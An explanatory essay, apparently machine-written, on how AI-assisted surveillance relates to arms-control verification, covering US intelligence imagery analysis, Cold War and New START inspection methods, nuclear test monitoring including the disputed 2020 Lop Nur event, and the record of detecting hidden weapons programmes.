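# AI-enabled surveillance, state power and the verification of arms agreements

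## What are AI-enabled surveillance and arms verification?

AI-enabled surveillance means collecting data on people, places or machines and having AI systems do most of the reading, matching and flagging. Arms verification is how states check whether other states are keeping their agreements to limit weapons. A state that wants to cheat on an agreement needs a hidden project, an undeclared weapons or AI programme that it is trying to conceal. States searching for such projects have long had more photographs and recordings than people to go through them. If AI systems can examine this material, hidden projects may become harder to conceal.

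### Collecting, interpreting and acting

Surveillance has three steps. The first is collecting information, as when a satellite photographs a port, an antenna records a telephone call or a camera films a street. The second is interpreting it, for example by working out that the grey shape on the quay is a missile launcher, or that the caller is discussing a shipment of centrifuge parts. Finally, somebody acts on the interpretation by sending an inspector, lodging a protest, making an arrest or ordering an attack.

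For a long time the second step held back the other two. Sensors and data storage became cheap, but a trained analyst could still look at only so many pictures in a day. This limited how much a state could watch, however much it recorded.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, ran into this limit some years ago. In a speech to the industry, *GEOINT 2018 Symposium* (2018), its then director, Robert Cardillo, repeated his estimate that the agency would need eight million analysts to read its future imagery by hand. He didn't explain how he calculated the figure, and he was asking companies for help at the time, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. The agency turned to computer vision. Engineers train a model on many past examples of an object, such as a type of aircraft, until it can recognise new ones.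 The model then searches incoming images and records what it finds in a database, and analysts focus on the entries that look important or odd.

By 2025 the agency was using AI to sift millions of such detections a day, as Frank Whitworth, a later director, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). He also described an army team of 20 people who used the agency's Maven software to match the speed of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. *‘No human hands’* (2025), from Breaking Defense, reported that some of the agency's intelligence products are now labelled as produced without human involvement. But Bredenkamp (2026), who directs the agency, told Congress in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* that the volume of data entering the agency would more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

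Much the same has happened with speech. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can find the relevant ones among millions of intercepts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The article adds that an analyst may receive a machine's correlations in seconds but then wait hours or days while other agencies check the sourcing and approve the product. A model can also find every truck in a province without being able to explain why the trucks are there. Algorithms are worse than human analysts at interpreting context, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

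AI can interpret surveillance data at low cost, which makes near-universal monitoring conceivable. Such monitoring would cover almost all people or sites of interest almost all the time. But somebody still has to collect the data, and a state that is hiding something will do its best to prevent that.

### The verification cycle

Arms verification also involves collecting, interpreting and acting, but it starts from an agreement. Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is gathering evidence of what a state is doing, with or without its consent, from verification, which is judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement. The Arms Control Association, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, says this judgement is made at the political level. For example, an analyst can report a new building at a missile base, but a government must decide whether to call it a violation.

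Arms verification is a cycle with five stages: a rule, a declaration, monitoring, a judgement and a response. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is one example. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes its system in detail. The rule is that states without nuclear weapons will not make them. Each of these states must declare all its nuclear material and where it is held, because some of the material and equipment used for nuclear power can also be used in a bomb programme. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor the declared sites by measuring the material, comparing buildings with their plans and keeping the sites under surveillance. The agency reports its conclusions every year. If something is badly wrong, other governments have to decide whether to demand an explanation,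 impose sanctions or threaten something worse. Their response often changes the rules for the next round.

Verification begins by asking a state for a list, even though the state might cheat, because inspectors can check a specific list more easily than they can find out what the state is doing in general. The list also makes violations easier to prove. Once a state has promised to declare every site of a certain kind, omitting one is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove what the site was for.

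The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a declaration and its completeness. To check correctness, inspectors visit the listed sites and see whether the contents match the declaration. They look for missing material and for secret production inside declared plants. Checking completeness is much harder because it means searching a whole country for something that may not exist, and failing to find it is only weak evidence that it isn't there. Hidden projects are a problem of completeness, so the main test of any new monitoring technology is whether it helps find them.

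### Three sources of evidence

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which work without access to the other side's territory. Negotiators deliberately left the term vague. In *Verification*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass reported the usual American explanation: the Soviet Union would not openly accept US intelligence activities based in third countries, and the United States would not accept a definition that excluded them. Krass saw the vagueness as an advantage because it leaves room for new technology.

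Satellites are good at finding things that are large, outdoors and slow to move, such as missile silos, airfields, submarines in port and construction sites. Repeated pictures of the same place show change, and radars can track a missile on a test flight. Ordinary satellite cameras cannot see through a roof or into a tunnel, and they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries or what a factory's owners intend to make next year. A state that knows when a satellite will pass can also move things indoors. To limit this problem, the main US-Soviet treaties of the 1970s forbade each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or hiding prohibited activities from them, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*.

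In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a facility under agreed rules. Unlike satellites, inspectors can open doors, count and weigh objects, take samples and put seals on containers so that they can tell later whether anyone has opened them. However, they can go only where the rules allow, usually with some notice, and they cannot visit sites they don't know about. The access that proves a host's compliance may also reveal secrets useful to an enemy, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

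Human sources include spies, defectors, whistleblowers and indiscreet officials. A single well-placed person can reveal a building's purpose, or even its existence, when other methods cannot. Baker notes that the IAEA depends partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to learn of undeclared sites. But no government can count on having a source inside the right programme, and sources lie, exaggerate and repeat rumours. Even a truthful source's evidence may be of little use in public, because publishing it could expose the source. Like human sources, intercepted messages can reveal what people know and intend, but a state gathers them from a distance.

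In a good investigation, each kind of evidence fills gaps left by the others. For example, a defector names a valley, satellite pictures show a guarded tunnel there with more power lines than a mine would need, and inspectors ask to go in.

### Detection, false alarms and time

Detection probability is the chance that somebody notices a violation of a given size within a given time. A monitoring system might be almost certain to reveal a hundred hidden missiles within five years but unlikely to reveal two within a month. A claim that a system "would catch cheating" therefore means little unless it specifies the size of the violation and the time allowed to detect it.

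A false alarm indicates a violation where there is none. Treating more things as suspicious raises the probability of detection but also produces more false alarms, each of which uses up inspectors' time or starts a quarrel between governments. Police use of live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people, is a simple illustration. London's Metropolitan Police counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, and credits the technology with more than 2,100 arrests in all. The British Transport Police had a similar error rate, with one false alert among more than 330,000 faces scanned at London stations, but they had no correct alerts, as the privacy campaigners at Big Brother Watch pointed out in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Systems with the same error rate can therefore be useful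 or useless, depending on how many genuine targets there are to find. Hidden weapons projects are rare, so any proposal to search for them with AI faces this difficulty.

Detection is timely if it comes early enough for other states to respond. Timeliness matters most where breakout is possible, meaning a rapid move from apparent compliance to a prohibited capability. A state that lawfully keeps a large stock of nuclear material and the equipment to process it can obey every rule until it decides to build a bomb, and inspectors who visit twice a year may arrive after the work is finished. Baker argues that weak monitoring does harm even before anyone cheats, because each state has less to fear from cheating and more reason to cheat in case others already are.

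### How much verification is enough?

No monitoring system finds everything, and Paul Nitze, a senior US arms negotiator, proposed a standard that accepts this. He held that if the other side breaks a treaty in a militarily significant way, we should detect it early enough to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in full in Mittelsteadt 2021, *AI Verification*). Nitze called verification that meets this standard "effective"; it is also commonly called "adequate."

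The alternative is to demand certainty that nobody is cheating. Nitze met that demand in January 1988, when he defended the treaty banning US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles before the Senate. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that he conceded the Soviet Union could hide some missiles and that no verification regime could rule this out. He argued that a few hidden missiles would not matter much. A force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to conceal, and without test flights the Soviet military would trust it less each year. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told the same committee that the Soviet Union could hide several weapons but not an effective military force, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). The IAEA likewise says that its own work offers credible assurance and that absolute assurance is impossible.

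Nitze's standard seems right, since a demand for certainty would rule out every arms agreement, but it leaves a good deal open. Whether a violation is militarily significant depends on the weapon and on who has it. One extra missile adds little to a force of thousands, whereas one nuclear bomb in the hands of a state that had none could change the politics of a region. The standard also doesn't settle disputes about the facts, which can be large. At the same hearing, Senator Jesse Helms cited a military intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 it had declared, while the CIA and the State Department accepted the declared number.

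Nitze's test requires that a state be able to respond in time, but a state that is able to respond may still choose not to. The conservative Heritage Foundation, in *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, complained that the United States had repeatedly found Soviet violations and then failed to react effectively. Even if one doubts the Foundation's reading of the record, better detection is of little use to a government that will not act on it.

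Verification can also help when it falls short of Nitze's standard. Mittelsteadt observes that parties may decide not to cheat if they cannot be sure of escaping detection. The IAEA likewise expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect cheating, although it admits that nobody can really measure the effect.

### Watching one's own people and watching a rival

People often confuse a state's surveillance of its own population with its surveillance of a rival. The AI systems may be nearly identical, but the state has much more power at home, where it controls the territory. It can put cameras on the streets, order telephone companies to hand over records, require everyone to carry identification and punish those who refuse. Its main constraints are law, politics and money. Abroad it has none of these powers. The rival can refuse entry, encrypt its messages, build underground and plant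 false evidence, and it has a professional security service to help. A police force's ability to pick a wanted man out of a crowd in London is therefore only weak evidence that an intelligence agency could find a weapons laboratory in a hostile country.

The law also often treats foreign and domestic surveillance differently. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2026) told the Senate that Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. In practice, foreign and domestic surveillance are hard to separate because foreigners write to Americans. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that collection under Section 702 also takes in Americans' messages, and that the government claims a right to search those messages without a warrant. Patel (2026), in *AI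 and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, erode the rules that protect Americans from this kind of surveillance. When few analysts were available, most of the messages an agency collected by accident went unread. A language model can process messages that analysts had no time to read, so an agency that acquires one to search foreign messages can also search many of its own citizens' messages, unless the law or the system's design prevents it.

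## How did the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's weapons and tests?

In the early Cold War the Soviet Union was largely closed to foreigners, and the United States knew little about its weapons. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the two countries would give each other plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the idea as spying. His objection had some merit, because the photographs would also have shown American bomber crews where to find Soviet bases, and the Soviet Union, as the more secretive country, had more to lose from an exchange.

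The United States then began flying U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory without permission in 1956. In August 1960, three months after a Soviet missile brought one down, the United States recovered its first satellite film from orbit. The Soviet Union soon had reconnaissance satellites too. Satellites gave both sides much of what Eisenhower had asked for. (A treaty allowing unarmed observation flights followed in 1992, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.) But satellites were little help in detecting underground explosions, which became the subject of the first long dispute over inspections.

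### Three inspections or seven

A nuclear explosion in the air, in space or under the sea is hard to hide because it gives off light, sound or radioactive debris that instruments can detect from far away. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground. Seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell these tremors from earthquakes, so American negotiators wanted to send inspectors to the sites of ambiguous tremors. By early 1963, Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

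The gap between three and seven inspections was hard to close because neither number was based on seismology. A quota of inspections works by deterrence, since a state planning a secret test cannot know which tremors the other side will choose to inspect. Nobody could calculate how much more deterrence seven visits would provide than three, or how much harm four more visits by possible spies would do. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. In August 1963 they agreed to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance. Underground tests remained legal as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

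Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, concludes that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Scientists can work out what an instrument will detect and how often it will give a false alarm, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Those who dislike a treaty can use the uncertainty against it. Opponents of a complete test ban had a favourite example in cavity decoupling, in which a state sets off a bomb inside a large underground chamber so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves. The method works, but a cheat has to find suitable rock, dig the chamber secretly and keep the radioactive gas in. Opponents assumed that a cheat would manage all of this, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences of getting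 caught.

Measurement can settle some of these disputes. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The Senate had still not approved the treaty in the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recalls in an article listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Geology caused much of the disagreement. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves, and the hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried those waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a test within the limit could appear to exceed it. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its tests and measure the yield directly. The Senate approved the treaty two years later.

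### Counting what satellites could see

Negotiators in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) avoided the dispute over inspectors by limiting things that satellites could count. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes rather than the number of missiles, which could be stored indoors. Because the agreement relied on national technical means of verification, such as satellites, it banned interfering with them or deliberately concealing weapons from them.

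A standing commission dealt with complaints. In 1973, for example, the United States saw by satellite that the Soviet Union was digging what appeared to be extra silos. Soviet officials said they were underground launch-control posts, and the United States accepted this after watching them for longer. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that the Americans had put over some of their own silos during construction, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

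Counting launchers left the number of warheads unlimited, and both countries were learning to put several on one missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, addressed this by counting every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if a side had tested that type with them. Each side could follow the other's tests with radars and radio receivers, and the treaty restricted the encryption of data that missiles transmitted in flight. The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments broadly followed its limits for several years.

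Satellites also exposed the clearest Soviet violation of the period. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States called it a violation and later refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was removed. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

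This violation was very easy to verify. The radar was enormous and outdoors, it took years to build, and its position alone broke the rule. Even so, the Soviet Union took six years after the photograph to admit the violation, and did so only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. Detection was still timely by Nitze's standard, since the radar never went into operation.

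### Inspectors inside the fence

Missiles on trucks were harder to monitor because they could move between satellite passes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to verify than a limit on numbers because finding a single missile is enough to show a violation, without counting the rest.

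The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Inspectors checked the lists, then watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, by 1991. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year towards the end. The most intrusive checks were at the factories. At Votkinsk, the Soviet Union made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what came out of the gate. They used an X-ray machine to check the missile canisters. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a rocket plant in Utah.

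Baker finds that the verification systems of the INF Treaty and its strategic successors had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is a good record, but it cannot include violations that nobody discovered. Inspectors also missed a smaller violation. The Soviet Union had supplied East Germany with SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned, and left them off its declaration. They came to light in 1990, when a change of government led East Germany to disclose them. Verification could still count as adequate, since a few dozen shorter-range missiles would hardly have changed a war in Europe.

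The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. In the late 2000s Russia began flight-testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. American intelligence said in 2018 that Russia had used a loophole. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to American intelligence, Russia tested the missile from a fixed launcher at well over 500 kilometres, then from a truck at under 500, so that neither set of tests looked illegal by itself.

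Russia first denied having any such missile. When Washington identified it as the 9M729, Russia said that its range was 480 kilometres, and in 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers. The canister was little evidence of the missile's range, and the United States, which published little of its own evidence, did not change its mind. Russia complained in turn that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 with neither dispute resolved. American intelligence had detected the 9M729, but only after Russia had been testing it for some time, and Russia was still able to deploy it.

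### From START to New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, applied the INF methods to the long-range weapons that mattered most to both countries. Many of its rules concerned mobile missiles. For example, after these missiles left their bases for an exercise, the other side could inspect up to 40 per cent of the bases involved, according to an official analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. The parties also exchanged data from missile test flights. But START still did not count actual warheads. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of launchers to get an upper limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

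New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The two countries had to declare their forces within 45 days and update this data every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Between updates, they notified each other when weapons moved.

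Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier, which helped inspectors account for each one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. An inspector without identifiers could only count the missiles at a base, whereas a missile whose identifier is missing from the database is evidence of cheating even if the total is correct.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could count warheads. The other eight were "Type Two" visits to places that held only non-deployed systems, such as storage sites.

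### How an inspector checked one missile

In August 2011, ten Russian inspectors made the first New START visit to the American missile base at Minot, North Dakota, on 24 hours' notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*. The inspectors named the site only after they landed in the United States. The base then had to stop moving missiles and launchers in or out, so that it could not hide a problem while the team was travelling.

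At the base, American officers told the Russian inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile to open. The method depends on this order, because the Americans had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose.

The inspectors read the missile's identifier and compared it with the database. An American crew then removed the front section, which holds the warheads, and took it somewhere the inspectors could see it. The rules for this step go back to START. If the crew separated the front section inside the silo, at most two inspectors could look in, for no more than one minute, to confirm that no part of it remained there.

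The hosts covered each warhead before the viewing. Inspectors could count the covered objects but could not see the warheads' exact shape, which might reveal something about their design. If the hosts said one of the objects was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. The inspectors compared their warhead count with the number in the briefing. Slides prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show the last stage, in which the two team chiefs sign a factual report of what happened on site.

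Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but their chance of finding a violation grew with each random check. Suppose that a country had put extra warheads on one missile in ten. If the other side used all ten of its Type One visits in a year to check missiles chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Over three years it would be about 96 per cent. If the country had overloaded only one missile in fifty, the chance would be just 18 per cent a year. Inspectors were therefore likely to discover cheating on a scale that mattered but could easily miss a few extra warheads. The checks also did not cover warheads in storage, which New START did not limit and which either country could have loaded onto its missiles after leaving the treaty.

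### Was New START weaker than START?

The Senate approved New START in December 2010 after much debate over its verification. The new treaty allowed fewer inspections than the 28 a year under START and dropped the permanent monitors at Votkinsk. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* called the result not even a pale reflection of the old system. It argued that verification should get stricter as arsenals shrink, because a given amount of cheating then matters more. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* attributes the changes to a wish for a cheaper and simpler system, a changed relationship with Russia and the different limits in the new treaty.

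Defenders of the treaty replied that inspections had not really been cut. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reckoned that one Type One visit covered as much as two START inspections, so ten of them and eight Type Two visits equalled the old 28. There were also fewer sites to inspect, with 35 in Russia compared with 70 across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START. Even if each visit is counted only once, 18 visits to 35 sites is about one for every two sites, a slightly higher rate than under START. This seems a fair answer on inspections, but it does not address the complaint about Votkinsk, where the United States lost a direct count of new missiles leaving the factory.

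At first, both sides used all the inspections they were allowed, with each carrying out 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reported that they had made 328 inspections between them and exchanged 19,852 notifications by early 2020. Both countries declared that they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, but Russia objected to how the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers that it no longer counted, the Arms Control Association noted. Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions were permanent.

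### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those that the 1963 treaty left legal. It is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either not ratified it or withdrawn ratification. Its monitoring network operates anyway. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the network before governments agreed on the treaty. Daley cites this as evidence that joint technical work can precede a political bargain.

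The network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Seismic stations record tremors, underwater microphones detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound sensors detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They are important because seismic waves can indicate an explosion but not whether it was nuclear.

A seismic station records a signal when the last few moments of shaking are strong enough compared with the longer-term average. Many stations have an array of sensors, and combining their readings makes weak signals easier to detect. In theory, 16 sensors are four times as sensitive as one (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Computers then work out which signals from different stations came from the same event, and analysts review the results. To decide whether the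 event was an explosion, they look at the kinds of wave it produced. An explosion pushes outwards on the rock and makes strong compressional waves, whereas an earthquake is mostly a sideways slip and tends to make stronger shear waves.

The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). Floyd heads the organisation that runs the network. North Korea announced the tests rather than trying to conceal them, but their detection does show that the sensors work. The network has also helped to rule out false alarms. A few weeks after the last test, China's earthquake agency called a tremor in North Korea a suspected explosion, but the test-ban organisation's chief at the time judged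 it unlikely to be man-made, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'*.

Such judgements may become harder near old test sites. Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* (September 2026) summarises a study in *Science* that identified 1,399 local earthquakes around the North Korean site. The earthquakes became more frequent after the 2017 test and continued through 2025, because the explosions had damaged the crust and set off dormant faults.

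### The tremor at Lop Nur

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior U.S. State Department official for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 that was too small for the network to identify, and of using decoupling to hide it. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that earlier American reports had expressed concern about Chinese activities without directly alleging a violation. China called the charge groundless and said that Washington wanted a pretext to resume its own tests.

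The public evidence is a tremor of about magnitude 2.75, which a station in Kazakhstan recorded from around 450 miles away. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said the tremor came from Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, and saw very little possibility that it was anything but an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found the same signal and agreed that its compressional waves were strong enough to be consistent with an explosion. But earthquakes can produce similar signals, which are especially hard to tell apart from explosions with data from only one good station, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

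The test-ban organisation's statements gave both governments something to cite, but they neither cleared China nor supported the American account. On 6 February, Floyd said that the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day in question. A Chinese ambassador cited this as a rebuttal in an interview published by China's Foreign Ministry (2026). In a second statement on 17 February, Floyd (2026) reported two very small events in the area, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had given. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said that the data alone could not establish their cause.

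Decoupling also makes the size of any explosion uncertain. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that an ordinary underground explosion producing this signal would have a yield of perhaps tens of tons, but that a large cavity could conceal one of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences that put the greatest recorded reduction in signal at a factor of 70, in salt, and estimated only 20 to 40 in rock. China's past underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. With a reduction of 20 to 40, a signal that looked like 20 tons could have come from an explosion of 400 to 800 tons.

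Hiding a nuclear test in an underground cavity would be hard to do in secret. Kitov estimates that hiding an explosion of about one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means digging out more than 30,000 cubic metres of rock. Gas could still leak through cracks and reveal the test. But he notes that the Soviet Union did once hide a decoupled explosion, at Azgir, from seismic stations abroad.

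Better software can find weaker signals. Kitov searched the network's data from three days around the alleged test for wave patterns that matched past events in the region. This method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin had one. That one was too strong to be the alleged test. The timing of the others suggested to him that most came from mines and other industry, but no analyst had yet reviewed them. A lower threshold would help find small tests but would leave analysts with many more harmless blasts to explain. The method should work best at known test sites, where old explosions provide a pattern to match. Liang mentions a 2020 report that put the possible threshold there at a few tons or less.

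A small Chinese test is possible but unproven on the public evidence. The United States may have other intelligence, but Yeaw would not tell NPR whether it does. If the treaty were in force, other states could request an on-site inspection. The alleged test's military significance depends on its size. According to the National Academies study, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help to improve designs. China would probably learn more from each new test than the United States would, because it has carried out 45 declared tests and the United States more than a thousand.

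The United States has made a similar charge against Russia. The State Department said in a report covering 2020 that Russian experiments had produced some nuclear yield, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. DiNanno repeated the accusation in February 2026 without giving details, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The test ban covers any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, and no seismic network can verify a limit of zero. In September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

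### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that Russian inspectors did not have equal access, the Arms Control Association reported. The State Department declared Russia in violation in January 2023. It still thought that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. American intelligence could evidently still make a rough estimate of Russia's warheads, at least while the results of past inspections were fairly recent.

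According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and stopped sending notifications the next month. The last Russian figures in that account, from March 2022, are 1,474 deployed warheads on 526 missiles and bombers. The United States called the suspension "irresponsible and unlawful," as quoted in NTI's *New START Treaty*, and began withholding its own notifications in June.

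New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). President Donald Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at this stage. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

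By October, the two countries had no arms control treaties, informal understandings or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* A few agreements on preventing accidental war survive, including one from 1971, but they do not limit arsenals. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

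Each side still has its satellites, radars and spies, although New START's ban on interfering with satellites and other national technical means has lapsed. The test-ban network is also still running. But Russia's promise also covers the number of warheads on its missiles, which inspectors used to count. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate in February 2026 that if Washington began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could do the same and pull ahead.

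## How well have inspectors and spies found hidden weapons programmes?

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly checked each other's declared weapons. When a government secretly builds weapons it has promised not to have, inspectors have no list to start from. The table lists eight hidden programmes. The dates are approximate because some of these governments have never given a full account. "In time" means early enough for other states to act before the programme produced usable weapons.

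| Hidden programme | How long it stayed hidden | What first exposed it | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 15 years, to 1989 | A defector | No |
| South African nuclear bombs | Over a decade, to 1993 | A satellite found the test site in 1977; the government disclosed the bombs in 1993 | No: South Africa built six, then dismantled them |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 9 years, to 1991 | A defector, after a war had let inspectors in | Yes, because of the war |
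| North Korean plutonium | About 3 years, to 1992 | Inspectors' samples | Probably, but nobody stopped the programme |
| Iranian enrichment, including Natanz | About 17 years, to 2002 | An exile group | Yes |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | About 3 years, to 2009 | Western intelligence, by undisclosed means | Yes |
| Syrian reactor | About 6 years, to 2007 | Photographs from inside the building | Yes: Israel bombed it |
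| Syrian chemical weapons missing from its 2013 declaration | Months for the first gaps; the full extent is still unclear | Inspectors' samples and questions | No: Syria used sarin again in 2017 |

### How nuclear safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent, and bomb designers prefer about 90. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest part of building a bomb, so the IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, concentrate on these materials. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states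 in 2024*, although they cover only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers.

Material accounting works much like a stocktake in a shop. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It should be zero in a store of sealed fuel rods, but it almost never is in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because scales and samples have errors and some material sticks to the pipes.

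The IAEA uses the "significant quantity" to decide how large a difference matters. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

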